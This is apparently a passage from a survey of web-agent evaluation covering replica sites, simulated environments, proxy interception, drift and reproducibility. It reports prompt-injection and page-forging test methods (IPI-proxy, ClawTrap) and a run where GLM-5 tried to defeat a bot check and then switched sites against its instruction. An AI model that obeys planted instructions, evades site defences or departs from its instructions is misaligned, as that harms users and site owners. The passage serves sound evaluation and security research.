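Training provides another test of fidelity, because a model that learned from unrealistic responses should do badly on real sites. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on WebHarbor from the same starting point as OpenWebRL, which had been trained on live websites. Their model scored 81.2% on live WebVoyager, against 74.1% for OpenWebRL, even though its training excluded the replicas of WebVoyager's 15 sites. What it learned on replicas was therefore useful on real sites. The two models also trained on different tasks,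 so the seven-point advantage may be due to better tasks rather than to replicas.

### Environments that a language model invents

Some developers avoid building a replica by having a language model imitate the environment. When the agent calls a tool, such as one that books a table, the model writes the response in the tool's place. Developers can also base these responses on production logs, or use a second model to play the user.

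*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can imitate an environment, using 400 tool calls from 167 small environments with working code. For each call, a model received the stored data, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's response and list every change to the data. The predicted changes counted as correct only if applying them to the starting data gave exactly the data that the real code produced.

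All seven models got the data right in at least 99% of cases when nothing should have changed, but in only 10% to 23% of cases when something should have. Enabling the models' reasoning raised the latter to between 19% and 25%. With exactly five changes, no model exceeded 4%. Models did better on some calls with seven or more changes because those calls repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten dates in a row.

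The responses were much more accurate than the underlying data. When the data should have changed, GLM-5 predicted the right response 82% of the time but the right data only 21% of the time. On a simulated booking service, a model with this weakness might confirm a reservation without recording it. An agent that later looked up the reservation would find nothing, and the tester might blame the agent for an error in the simulation.

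Some models also invented rules. In one case, the real code accepted all three wildlife sightings that the agent submitted. Three models rejected them for invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. Another model rejected them as duplicates made within one minute, although they were more than eleven days apart.

Exact matching makes these results look somewhat worse than they would be in practice. Among the failures with at least three changes, 23% to 28% involved a value such as the current time, which a model can't determine without running the code. A booking with a timestamp off by a few seconds would rarely spoil a test. But the models also had the advantage of receiving the complete data and code at every step. A tester who has working code can run it, so simulation by a language model is most useful where no such code exists, and there the model has less information to work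 from.

### Faults that raise or lower scores

The table lists common faults in replicas, with examples from a restaurant-booking site. The effects are relative to the score the agent would get on the original.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing actions | The agent tries to choose a restaurant on the map, but the map is only a picture | Lowers it |
| Missing alternatives | The search returns one restaurant, so the agent can't choose wrongly | Raises it |
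| Shortcuts | The agent can skip the search by opening a predictable web address | Raises it |
| Leaked answers | The right restaurant always comes first, or its name repeats the user's requirements | Raises it |
| Thin pages | Each restaurant has two reviews to read instead of two hundred | Raises it, unless the agent needs the missing details |
| No login or bot defences | The agent starts in the user's account and meets no CAPTCHA | Raises it |
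| No other users | The last table stays free however long the agent takes | Raises it |
| Narrow success check | The program rejects a valid booking because the phone number has a space in it | Lowers it |

Most of these faults make a replica easier than its original, but few researchers have measured by how much. WebArena, for example, normally logs the agent in automatically. When Wang and colleagues instead gave four small models the username and password, the models' scores fell by 1.8 to 4.9 points. Bot defences probably matter more, since they blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in the same team's experiments.

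A narrow check can instead understate an agent's performance by rejecting valid solutions. On WebHarbor's own test set, the checking programs passed GPT-6 Astra on 86.7% of tasks, while an agent acting as judge passed it on 95.4%. The difference may include both valid solutions that the programs failed to recognise and failures that the judge missed. Wang and colleagues had already discarded tasks on which the two methods often disagreed, so the difference could be larger on an unfiltered set.

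Builders can remove some of these faults. WebHarbor's instructions require at least five near misses for each task, such as a restaurant that meets every requirement except the price, and allow no more than half of the search results to match fully. WebForge sends each site's files to the browser, where an agent could read the answer in the code, so its builders encrypt the data. On some tasks, the site also shows a completion code that depends on what the agent has done, and wrong results can produce deceptive codes.

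REAL has a related weakness. Its harness can give an agent low-level control of the browser, including running code in the page. Since the browser also stores the data used to judge success, an agent could in principle write a booking straight into storage without using the booking form. Such shortcuts may also distort rankings, because a more capable agent is more likely to find them.

### What testers can do only on a replica

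A replica lets an agent cancel orders, delete emails or pay with an invalid card without harming anyone. About 36% of WebHarbor's tasks change stored data, and 32% require a login. Only one WebVoyager task requires one, and no Online-Mind2Web task does. REAL includes impossible tasks, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, to test whether the agent reports the problem or claims success.

Testers can also produce rare events on demand. REAL's imitation of Uber has settings that make the driver search or the booking fail, lengthen the wait, or raise the price. A tester can therefore run the same task with and without a failed booking, confident that nothing else on the site has changed.

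Access to the stored data reveals side effects that screenshots may not show. In one WebHarbor task, the agent must send an estate agency an enquiry using the contact details in the user's account, without changing the account. The checking program can compare every field of the account before and after the run.

Replicas also make large numbers of runs practical. Restoring a WebHarbor site takes 6.7 seconds on average and checking the result takes 4.0, so together they add about 11 seconds to each run. Amazon uses replicas to train Nova Act by trial and error, which requires many attempts. Measuring small improvements also requires many runs. If one version of an agent succeeds 90% of the time and another 92%, a developer needs about 3,200 independent runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. On a real restaurant site, that would mean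 about 6,400 test bookings.

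## Interception: changing or blocking what passes between agent and site

A replica lets the tester change one detail and keep everything else the same, but someone has to build it first. *Interception* uses a program between the agent and the site to read, change, delay or block what passes between them. This gives the tester some of the same control over a site they didn't build.

### How the program gets into the connection

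Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which normally keeps anyone in between from reading or altering it. When a browser connects, the site presents a certificate, a digital document used to prove its identity. The browser accepts the certificate only if an authority on the computer's trusted list has signed it.

Testers get around this by adding an authority of their own to the list on the agent's computer. A *proxy*, which is a program that passes on traffic for another program, can then take the site's place in the connection. The tool in *WAREX* uses an open-source proxy called mitmproxy, and works like this:

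1. The agent's browser requests a page from the booking site, and its network settings send the request to the proxy.
2. The proxy presents a certificate for the booking site that the tester's own authority has signed. The browser accepts it, so the proxy can decrypt the request.
3. The proxy opens a separate encrypted connection to the real site and forwards the request.
4. The site responds as it would to any visitor. The proxy decrypts the response and compares it with the tester's rules.
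5. Depending on the rules, the proxy passes the response on unchanged, alters it, delays it or replaces it with an error page.

A rule specifies what to do and when. It can apply to one web address or to every address that fits a pattern, and it can take effect on the first visit, on every third visit or at a random moment in the run. For example, a tester could make the page listing free tables fail on the first visit and load on the second, to see whether the agent tries again.

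Interception doesn't require changes to the agent's code or the site's code, but the tester needs control of the computer on which the agent runs. A tester usually can't install a certificate for a commercial agent that runs on its developer's servers. Interception also doesn't work with programs that accept only one particular certificate for a site. Routing traffic through the proxy made runs in *WAREX* about 10% longer on average.

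Testers can also intercept inside the browser or the harness, and where they intercept affects what they can test. If the harness adds a pop-up only to the screenshot that the model receives, the pop-up doesn't exist on the page, so clicking on it does nothing. A proxy adds the pop-up to the page itself, so the agent can click on it and the tester can see what the agent does next.

### An experiment with one changed detail

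Interception lets a tester check whether a "best seller" label affects which of two products an agent buys. The tester can add the label to a product regardless of its merits and compare runs with and without it. Records of purchases from a real shop wouldn't isolate the label's effect, because best-selling products may also be cheaper or have better reviews.

Say the agent chooses the product in 25 of 50 control runs and in 40 of 50 runs with the label. The rates are 50% and 80%, so the estimated effect is 30 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

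√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12 points to about 48. The label almost certainly made a difference, but the tester can't tell whether the effect was modest or very large. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many runs, or 200 in each condition.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and differ only in the label, and the result applies only to this pair of products. On a live shop, the tester should run the two conditions in random order, so that an overnight price change doesn't look like an effect of the label. The control runs should also go through the proxy, with the rules switched off, in case the proxy itself affects the agent or the site. *WAREX* included this condition in its experiments, and the proxy alone did not lower success rates.

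### What sways an agent's purchases

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this design on a large scale in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. Their system, ABxLab, edits a page's content after the browser loads it and before the model receives it. They had 17 models choose between two products of the same kind, each open in its own browser tab, and ended each run when the agent put one in the basket.

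The experiment used 50 pairs of products and ten short statements, such as that a product was a best seller or that it couldn't be returned. For each statement, every pair appeared once without it, once with it on one product and once with it on the other, which made 1,500 runs per model. The experiment was then repeated with pairs that had equal ratings, and again with the prices made equal as well. With some smaller experiments, the total came to over 80,000 runs. For comparison, 30 people made 1,500 choices between the original pairs.

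The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance of choosing a product in the original pairs, for people and for five of the models. Several of the smaller effects are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Added statement | Opened first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +16.7 |
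| Claude Sonnet 4 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | −9.2 |
| o4-mini | +81.2 | +12.4 | +8.5 | +11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +30.2 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | +88.8 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. This holds for ratings, to which 16 of the 17 models responded more strongly than people did, but not for the added statements, which affected nine of the 17 models less than they affected people. The statements had their largest effects, up to 62 points, in pairs with equal ratings and prices, but the people never saw such pairs. The people also chose in an interface built for the study and didn't have to browse between tabs.

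A large effect isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent with no other instructions can reasonably prefer a product that is rated higher or offered as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". But the order in which the agent opened the tabs has no bearing on which product is better, so GPT-4.1 Nano's strong preference for the first product is a fault.

ABxLab also shows how interception can separate causes that normally occur together. When the ratings were equal, most models strongly preferred the cheaper product, GPT-5 by 75.5 points. They might have been responding to the price or to something else about cheap products, such as their brands or descriptions. The researchers then made the displayed prices equal and left the rest of each page unchanged. The preference disappeared, so the models had been responding to the price itself.

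When ratings and prices were equal, the added statements moved GPT-5's choices by 53.3 points, compared with 13.4 in the original pairs. Agents seem to rely on ratings first, then on price, and on other cues when those two don't settle the choice. A label's effect on an agent therefore depends on how else the products differ. The user's instructions also matter, since the effect of expert recommendations nearly vanished when the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust them.

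These experiments all used OneStopMarket, WebArena's imitation shop, and offered only two products at a time. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth to isolate causes. Their results are good evidence that a label can change what an agent buys, but 53 points is not an estimate of the label's effect on Amazon, where an agent might compare forty products with different prices and ratings.

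### Failed connections and slow scripts

Interception can also make a working site seem broken. *WAREX* tested agents on WebArena's self-hosted sites, REAL's replicas and WebVoyager's live sites, adding one kind of fault at a time. To simulate a network error, a proxy waited ten seconds and then returned an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned the standard message that something went wrong on the site's end. A person would probably reload the page in either case, so the researchers also tried telling the agents to do that.

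| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, agent told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, agent told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

All of these agents ran on GPT-4o, so their success rates are far below those of current models. The changes between conditions are more informative. On WebArena, agents tended to give up after a network error, and the average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2. The WebVoyager agent carried on for longer than usual but still completed almost nothing. Its harness sends it to Google when a page fails, which often helps if one site is faulty but not if the whole connection appears to be down.

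The instruction to reload removed nearly all of the loss on WebVoyager, which suggests that the agent could recover but needed to be told to. On REAL, the same instruction made no meaningful difference after a network error, since 4.5% and 3.6% are five and four tasks out of 112.

A third fault delayed some of a page's scripts, the code that makes its buttons and menus work, by ten seconds. This lowered success on WebArena and REAL but had almost no effect on WebVoyager's live sites. A tester who used only the replicas would have greatly overestimated the effect of slow scripts on the live sites.

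*WAREX* attributes this to the number of scripts on each page. A live site loads many, so delaying five of them leaves most of the page working, while a replica loads few and may lose its essential functions. The agents also differed. Those on WebArena and REAL controlled the browser through a program called Playwright and got noticeably worse with delays of more than five seconds. The WebVoyager agent used Selenium instead and got worse only with delays of more than thirty seconds. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sites from that of the software, but running the same agent in both settings would. Delaying the same share of each page's scripts, rather than the same number, would also make the disturbance more comparable.

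### Planted instructions and forged pages

Proxies are also useful for security testing. In one *WAREX* experiment, the proxy added a pop-up to REAL's replicas. The pop-up offered a prize and linked to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked on it in 97% of 112 tasks, and Qwen2.5-VL, which clicked least often of the three models tested, did so in 87%.

A common threat to agents is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts an instruction into content the agent will read, such as a restaurant review, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Benchmarks for this attack usually put the instruction on a page made for the test. But companies often restrict their agents to a list of approved sites, so these agents can't open the test page, and lifting the restriction would change the system the company wants to test.

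*IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test in which the agent visits only its approved sites and a proxy adds a planted instruction to the page on its way back to the agent. The proxy changes neither the agent's request nor the site, so no other visitor sees the instruction. The toolkit includes 820 instructions from six published benchmarks. Testers can separately vary the instruction, its position and the way it appears in the page to find out which of these makes an agent fail.

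Many of the planted instructions are for the agent to send information to an outside address. The toolkit includes a server at such an address to record any message that arrives. A recorded message is strong evidence that the agent obeyed, and collecting it doesn't require access to the agent's own logs. The server would miss an agent that obeyed in some other way, for example by recommending the attacker's restaurant. Chen and colleagues describe the design but report no test results.

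Zhao and Cui (2026), in *ClawTrap*, use a proxy to forge larger parts of what an agent sees. Their system can replace a whole page, put a false message on top of a real page, or change selected text. In one of two demonstrations, they asked agents what was on the BBC's website and returned an invented front page. GPT-5-mini summarised the false headlines as news. GPT-5.4 flagged that this was not the normal BBC homepage, suggested that something on the network might be rewriting it, and proposed checking the BBC's news feed. In the other demonstration, they added a fake warning to Google's homepage. GPT-5.4 and two other large models recognised that the warning didn't belong there, while GPT-5-nano described the page without raising concern.

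Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models cope better with tampering. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. They present two demonstrations without success rates and call their evaluation preliminary.

The two systems also represent different attackers, so an agent that resists one could still fall for the other. An outsider can't rewrite pages from an encrypted site unless the agent's computer trusts the outsider's certificate, so ClawTrap mainly represents a compromised computer or a hostile company network. IPI-proxy represents a more ordinary attacker who posts a comment on a legitimate site, and its proxy is just a convenient way to insert that comment.

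GPT-5.4's suspicion also makes a good result harder to interpret. An agent that rejects a forged page because it suspects the network might still accept the same false claim on a page that arrived normally. Such suspicion is one form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can also affect other test designs.

### What the real server still has on record

A proxy changes only what the agent sees, so the server's records can contradict the altered page. Suppose a restaurant has a table free at seven o'clock and the tester makes that slot look full. The agent may still see it as free on the restaurant's other booking page or in the confirmation email for a different booking. Making a full slot look free causes trouble sooner, because the agent will choose it and the restaurant's server will refuse the booking. A capable agent may notice the inconsistency,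 and even one that doesn't is working on a site that doesn't behave like a real one.

Short tasks mostly avoid the problem of original details reappearing on later pages. In ABxLab, each run ended when the agent put a product in the basket, so no agent reached a checkout where the original price might have reappeared. For a longer task, the tester has to write rules for every page where the altered detail could appear, and at some point building a replica becomes easier.

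A tester who simulates a fault also has to decide whether the server receives the request. Suppose the agent presses "Reserve" to book a table and sees an error. If the proxy never forwarded the request, no booking exists and the agent should try again. If the proxy forwarded the request and replaced only the confirmation, the table is already booked and a second attempt would book another. Since the agent sees the same error in both cases, it should check its existing bookings before it retries. On a live site, testing whether the agent does this requires making a real booking.

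### Blocking the final request

Testers intercept outgoing traffic mainly to prevent such bookings. ClawBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including ordering food, applying for jobs and booking appointments. Its software recognises the final request by its address, its type and the fields it should contain. It then blocks the request, saves the contents for the judge and ends the run. The saved contents show exactly which date, party size and name the restaurant would have received.

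Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, errands that require an identity document or a code sent to a phone, paid subscriptions, and payments with no safe point at which to stop. They also checked whether the agents' other requests could have done damage. About 178,000 of these were of kinds that can change data on a server, but nearly all concerned advertising, security checks or ordinary page content. Of the 464 that looked like submissions or payments, none had completed an order or an application.

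The final request is not blocked in every task. According to Zhang and colleagues' documentation, the blocking rule for tasks that require payment deliberately matches nothing, so the order request reaches the site and the purchase fails because the agent's credit card is invalid. Agents also register accounts during their runs when a site requires it, which leaves fake accounts on some sites.

The captured request is also missing from many successful runs. Eight models made 1,224 runs for the original paper, and their success rates add up to 215 successes. Only 111 runs triggered the block, so in at least 104 of the successes the judge had no captured request and had to rely on the video, screenshots and other records.

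The judge's accuracy therefore matters. It agreed with human reviewers on 85% of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, but the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13 others, so they did not agree on a single success. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewers 91.5% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreement was 93%. The judge passed 51 runs and the reviewers passed 53, including 47 that both passed. The judge itself ran on Sonnet 4.6, but these figures give no sign that it favoured its own model's runs overall.

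A block can also trigger too early. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to buy two skincare products. It put them in the basket, opened the checkout and was typing the address when the run stopped. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of an agent failing to commit to the last step. But they also note that the shop's page had automatically sent a request with empty address fields, which set off the interception check. The run lasted 173 seconds, too short for either of the benchmark's time limits to have ended it, so the check probably stopped the agent before it could finish. The researchers had found no false alarms in 153 runs by people, but that evidently didn't rule them out in runs by agents.

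At publication, Sonnet 4.6 had the best score, 33.3%, and 68 of the 153 tasks were solved by no model. Zhang and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that live websites are much harder than controlled tests. Their newer results on the same tasks show that the harness was a large part of the difficulty. When they replaced the original harness, OpenClaw, with one called Hermes, Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.9% and GPT-5.4 rose from 6.5% to 25.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 61.4%. The sites may have changed between the two sets of runs, but records of the original experiment also suggest that the harness mattered. In at least half of GPT-5.4's runs with OpenClaw, the browser sent no requests, so the agent failed before it reached a live site.

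On the benchmark's second set of 130 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sent the right kind of final request in 54.6% of runs. Its success rate was 44.6% when the judge accepted any contents that didn't contradict the instruction, and 24.6% when the judge rejected ambiguous cases.

### When the site blocks the agent

Many live sites also try to detect and block automated visitors. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures closely and found that bot defences had played a part in eight. Under ClawBench's judging instructions, an agent that can't solve a CAPTCHA fails, but one that stops because a site demands a phone number passes if it did everything before that correctly. The agent may have no legitimate way past either obstacle, so its score depends partly on which one a site uses.

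Whether a blocked run should count as a failure depends on what the tester wants to claim. A tester describing how useful the agent is should count it, because the guest asked for a table and didn't get one. But the run should be left out of a claim about how well the model fills in booking forms, because the agent never reached the form.

Even a claim about usefulness holds only if customers' agents would meet the same block. ClawBench starts each run with a new browser profile that has no cookies or history. Its agents don't move the mouse, and they press keys 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, while people take about 200. People completed the tasks in the same browser environment, so the environment alone doesn't make the tasks impossible. A product that types the same way would probably run into the same defences, but an agent working in a customer's own browser, where the customer has been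 logged in for months, might not.

It is also unclear whether an agent should try to get past these defences. One task asked for a rental application on Zillow, a property website. GLM-5 encountered a check that visitors were human, correctly identified it as a defence against bots, and still tried to defeat it by simulating touches and mouse clicks. It then switched to another rental site, contrary to the instruction, and submitted nothing there either. The run took almost twelve minutes. An agent that had stopped at the check and told the user would also have scored zero, though Zillow and most users would prefer that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmark isn't intended for bypassing anti-bot systems, but its scoring gives agents a reason to try. Such attempts may also be unlawful.

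Testers can avoid some of these problems by reporting blocked runs as a separate outcome, along with whether the agent told the user about the block. Separating them can change the score considerably. The researchers examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures. If bot defences were involved in the same share of all 102, they affected about 31 runs. Excluding those runs would raise its success rate from 33% to about 42%. If it would have succeeded in all of them without the defences, the rate would be 54%. These figures are rough, because a sample of 26 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 50%.

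Leaving out blocked runs complicates comparisons between models, because a site may block one agent and admit another, so the models' scores may cover different tasks. The tester can make the comparison fair by dropping every task on which a site blocked any of the models. But this removes the best-defended sites from the test, so the scores no longer describe how agents do on the web as a whole.

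## Reproducibility and the drift of live sites

Two runs of the same live test can give different scores even if nobody has changed the agent. A site may block the agent on Monday and allow it on Thursday, and a restaurant with ten free tables this week may have none the next. *Drift* is change over time in a live site or its users that alters what a test measures.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

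People use "reproducible" for three different claims. In one common usage, a result is *repeatable* if the same team gets it again with the same materials, *reproducible* if another team gets it with those materials, and *replicable* if another team gets it with new materials, such as different tasks or sites that test the same ability.

Comparing real websites with controlled environments on each of the three notions of reproducibility gives mixed results. Yuan and colleagues instead treat reproducibility as a single property that benchmarks on real websites lack and controlled environments guarantee.

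Replicas are better for repeating a result because the team can restore the starting state, so most of the remaining variation comes from the model. On a live site, repeated runs are comparable only while the page stays the same.

Replicas also make it easier for another team to reproduce a result, provided that the first team has published its harness, the model is still available, and the second team can access the replica. That access can fail when the builders host the replica themselves. After a test on a live site, the second team can get the tasks and the harness but not the site as it was on the day of the test.

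Live tests help with replication because each new round uses partly new materials, and a finding that holds for several months has held despite some changes in the sites. Runs on WebArena always use the same few sites and also repeat the benchmark's mistakes. According to *WebChoreArena*, about 20% of WebArena's tasks have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task is to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category, but the expected answer is that the site can't sort by rating, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating failed.

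### What differs between two runs

The table lists the main sources of variation, using the restaurant example where possible.

| Source | Example | How to measure it | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sampling | The agent tries a different search first | Repeat the task on a replica | Reduce the randomness setting and average several runs |
| Site content | The Friday table has gone | Have a person attempt the task on the same day | Use a replica or saved pages |
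| Layout | A calendar replaces a list of dates | Replay recorded clicks and note where they fail | Use a replica |
| Region | A cookie notice covers the page | Run the same agent from several countries | Run every agent from one country |
| Bot defences | A CAPTCHA appears | Count blocked runs separately | Give every agent the same browser and type of connection |
| Judge | The judge passes a run it failed before | Judge the same recordings again and compare with people | Keep the judge's model, its instructions and the pages it checks |
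| Task changes | "Five stars" becomes "at least 4.5" | Compare the two task files | Publish every edit and exclusion |

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) turned part of Mind2Web into a live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, and ran six models three times each on its 104 test tasks. The standard deviation of a model's success rate ranged from 1.1 to 4.0 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between single runs of two models is weak evidence that one is better. These figures combine randomness in the models with changes on the sites. Repeated runs on a replica would show how much of the variation comes from the models.

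Location made a bigger difference. The same GPT-3.5 agent completed 16.5% of the tasks from a US address, 8.65% from the United Kingdom and 21.2% from Singapore. The standard deviation over three American runs was 2.0 points, so the British result is almost four standard deviations below the American average. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Akkil and colleagues mention two possible reasons for such differences: the sports site ESPN can change its layout with the visitor's location, and sites in the European Union must ask for consent to cookies.

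Another team also needs the same harness to reproduce a result. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes four entries to a competition on live websites, all using Claude Opus 4.6. Changes to the harness raised the score from 31 to 57 out of 100, though variation between runs may explain some of the difference. One fault was in the code that the organisers gave every team. The model's API shrank screenshots before the model saw them, and the code didn't correct for this, so every click landed at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. The harness also matters on frozen sites. On *WebPageBench*'s imitation sites, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 82.2% of tasks with one harness and 57.2% with another.

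An agent's score can depend on when its runs are judged. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 everyday requests that have many acceptable answers, such as finding a backpacking bag for under $75. A judge checks the agent's claims against the live pages it cites. When the researchers had the same completed runs judged three times, the average score fell from 69.0% initially to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30, as prices and availability changed. When they instead ran three agents afresh 30 days apart and judged the results promptly, the scores did not systematically fall.

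The request for a bag was still valid a month later, but the recommended bag might have sold out or cost more. To know whether an answer was right when the agent gave it, a tester should judge it at once or save the cited pages. Han similarly argues that in live tests with fixed answers, once a site has changed, only the record of the run and the final screen can show whether the agent was right.

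Workarounds for bot defences can also make results harder to reproduce. In *RMSWeb* (2026), the browser's identifying label triggered the Cambridge Dictionary's defences. The researchers ran that site's 43 tasks separately without the label, then merged the results with the rest. A team that didn't know this could use the same tasks and model and still get a lower score.

### When tasks expire

Some changes to a site make a task impossible. Pan and colleagues sampled 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the dataset's release and found that 96 of them, or 12%, had completely expired. They had excluded tasks with specific dates or times, which tend to expire soonest, so the share among everyday tasks is probably higher.

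Over three months of tracking, seven of the 542 remaining tasks expired, and the recorded steps for another eleven no longer matched the site. At that pace, about 5% of tasks would expire within a year and about 13% would need repair or removal. The higher figure of 47% from Xue and colleagues also includes tasks with outdated recorded solutions.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose that a live benchmark has 300 tasks, that 12% of them have expired, and that an agent completes 60% of those that still work. If the tester counts expired tasks as failures, the measured success rate is

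0.60 × (1 − 0.12) = 0.528

or 52.8%. The standard error that comes from using a sample of 300 tasks is

√(0.6 × 0.4/300) ≈ 0.028

or about 2.8 points. Expiry has lowered the score by 7.2 points, about two and a half times the standard error. A larger benchmark would have a smaller standard error, but if 12% of its tasks had expired, the score would still be 7.2 points too low.

Expired tasks can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose one agent scored 60% when all the tasks worked. A year later, 12% of the tasks have become impossible, and a better agent completes 65% of the rest. The newer agent would score 57.2% on the full set and look worse than the older one.

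Leaving out the 36 expired tasks corrects most of this error and raises the standard error only from 2.8 to 3.0 points. But the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the original set. If the agent would have completed only 40% of the 36 before they expired, its score on the other 264 would be 62.7%, not 60%.

### An audit of WebVoyager

Developers have to decide for themselves which tasks have expired, and their decisions can favour their own agents. Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published results on WebVoyager, which its creators have not maintained. Only four covered all 643 tasks. Google and OpenAI removed tasks without saying how many. Eight of the 11 results didn't include the country where the agent ran.

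Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult. If all 55 counted as failures, its reported score of 89% would fall to about 81%. Its staff also rechecked only the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or uncertain, so their corrections could only raise the score. Another company, Skyvern, made some tasks easier. For example, it changed a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating to one with at least 4.5 stars.

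More than 75 of the original tasks contained fixed dates that have since passed, which caused further differences. One team moved the dates forward eight months, while many others did not say what they did. A more distant date can make a task harder because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time.

Emergence WebVoyager, the revised benchmark by Akkil and colleagues, has 535 tasks and sets common rules. Each task names the site the agent must use, and a script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, such as a hotel stay that begins in 20 days. A request for a locksmith who is "open now" becomes a request for one open at 10 am. The tester may help with a CAPTCHA and may repeat a run that failed for an external reason, such as a site outage, but not one that failed because of the agent's reasoning or a bug in its software. The tester records a video of each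 run, preferably from a US address, and two researchers then judge it against written criteria.

The two judges agreed on 95.9% of runs. If each had passed about 69% of runs at random, they would have agreed 57% of the time, so their actual agreement was about 90% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is good evidence that other people would reach the same verdicts on the same videos, but it doesn't show that a second set of runs would produce the same success rate.

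Under these rules, OpenAI's Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, with success rates ranging from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues present the lower figure as a benefit of more rigorous evaluation, but they didn't use the same set of tasks as OpenAI. They removed questions that a model could answer from memory or a simple search, a type that made up about 15% of the original tasks, and added harder ones.

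A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks don't explain the whole difference. If Operator had completed all of the easiest 15%, it would have completed about 85% of the others. Akkil and colleagues describe about 10% of their new set as needing deeper reasoning, more steps or changing information. If Operator failed all of these and completed about 85% of the rest, it would score about 76%. The remaining seven or eight points would have to come from something else, such as the tasks OpenAI removed, stricter judging, the rule about which site to use, or changes to the sites or to Operator.

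### Should an agent have to cope with drift?

Pan and colleagues argue that agents have to adapt to a changing web to be useful in practice. On this view, testing on a frozen site leaves out one of the main difficulties of deployment. An agent that could book a table on OpenTable's old page may fail after the site moves its calendar, leaving the customer without a reservation.

Some failures on changed sites should count against the agent, but not all of them. If OpenTable moves its calendar, a person can still book the table, and the agent should be able to as well. If the restaurant has closed, nobody can make the booking, so counting the run as a failure provides no information about the agent. Testers can usually distinguish the two cases by having a person attempt the task on the same day.

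Even when a task remains possible after a site changes, an ordinary live test doesn't show how well an agent copes with the change, because there is usually no result from the same agent on an earlier version of the site. Agents tested in different months also face different changes. To measure adaptation, testers need to run the same tasks before and after a known change, which is much easier to arrange on sites they control.

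### Changing the site on purpose

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built three sites modelled on an encyclopedia, a news service and a shop. Each site has six versions, which share the same data but are based on different periods of web design. An early version might put the search box at the bottom of the page, while a later one has pop-up advertisements and an icon in place of a search button. The benchmark has 231 goals, which make 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

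Given screenshots with numbered labels on the controls, Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small vision-language model, had a success rate of 2.6% on the oldest version and 21.4% on the fourth. When it read the page's code instead, its success rate stayed between 20.4% and 27.8% across versions. A redesign can change a page's appearance more than its underlying structure, so agents that rely on screenshots may be more vulnerable to redesigns. People completed at least 95% of the tasks on every version, so the tasks were still possible on the old designs.

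Training on a single version made one agent worse on very different designs. The table gives percentage success rates for Qwen-3 4B, a small model that read a text outline of each page.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
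| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest version alone cut success on the fifth version by almost half. Training on five versions raised success on the sixth, which the model hadn't seen. But training on more versions also meant more examples. Ishmam and Marino report that success rises with the number of examples, so the gain may not be due to variety alone.

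These results are evidence that redesigns can affect an agent's score, but we can't use them to predict how much next year's redesign of a real site will lower it. The models were small, and most of the site versions come from earlier periods of the web. Models have probably seen more modern pages than old ones in training, so an old design may be harder for them than a new one.

In *SkillShift-Bench*, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026) studied agents that save successful procedures from earlier tasks and reuse them as "skills". They wrote 355 tasks for three self-hosted systems: GitLab for software projects, Magento for shops and WordPress for publishing. The agents learned on one version of each system and then attempted matching tasks on that version and on another version or theme. The goal, the relevant items, the necessary functions and the success criteria stayed the same.

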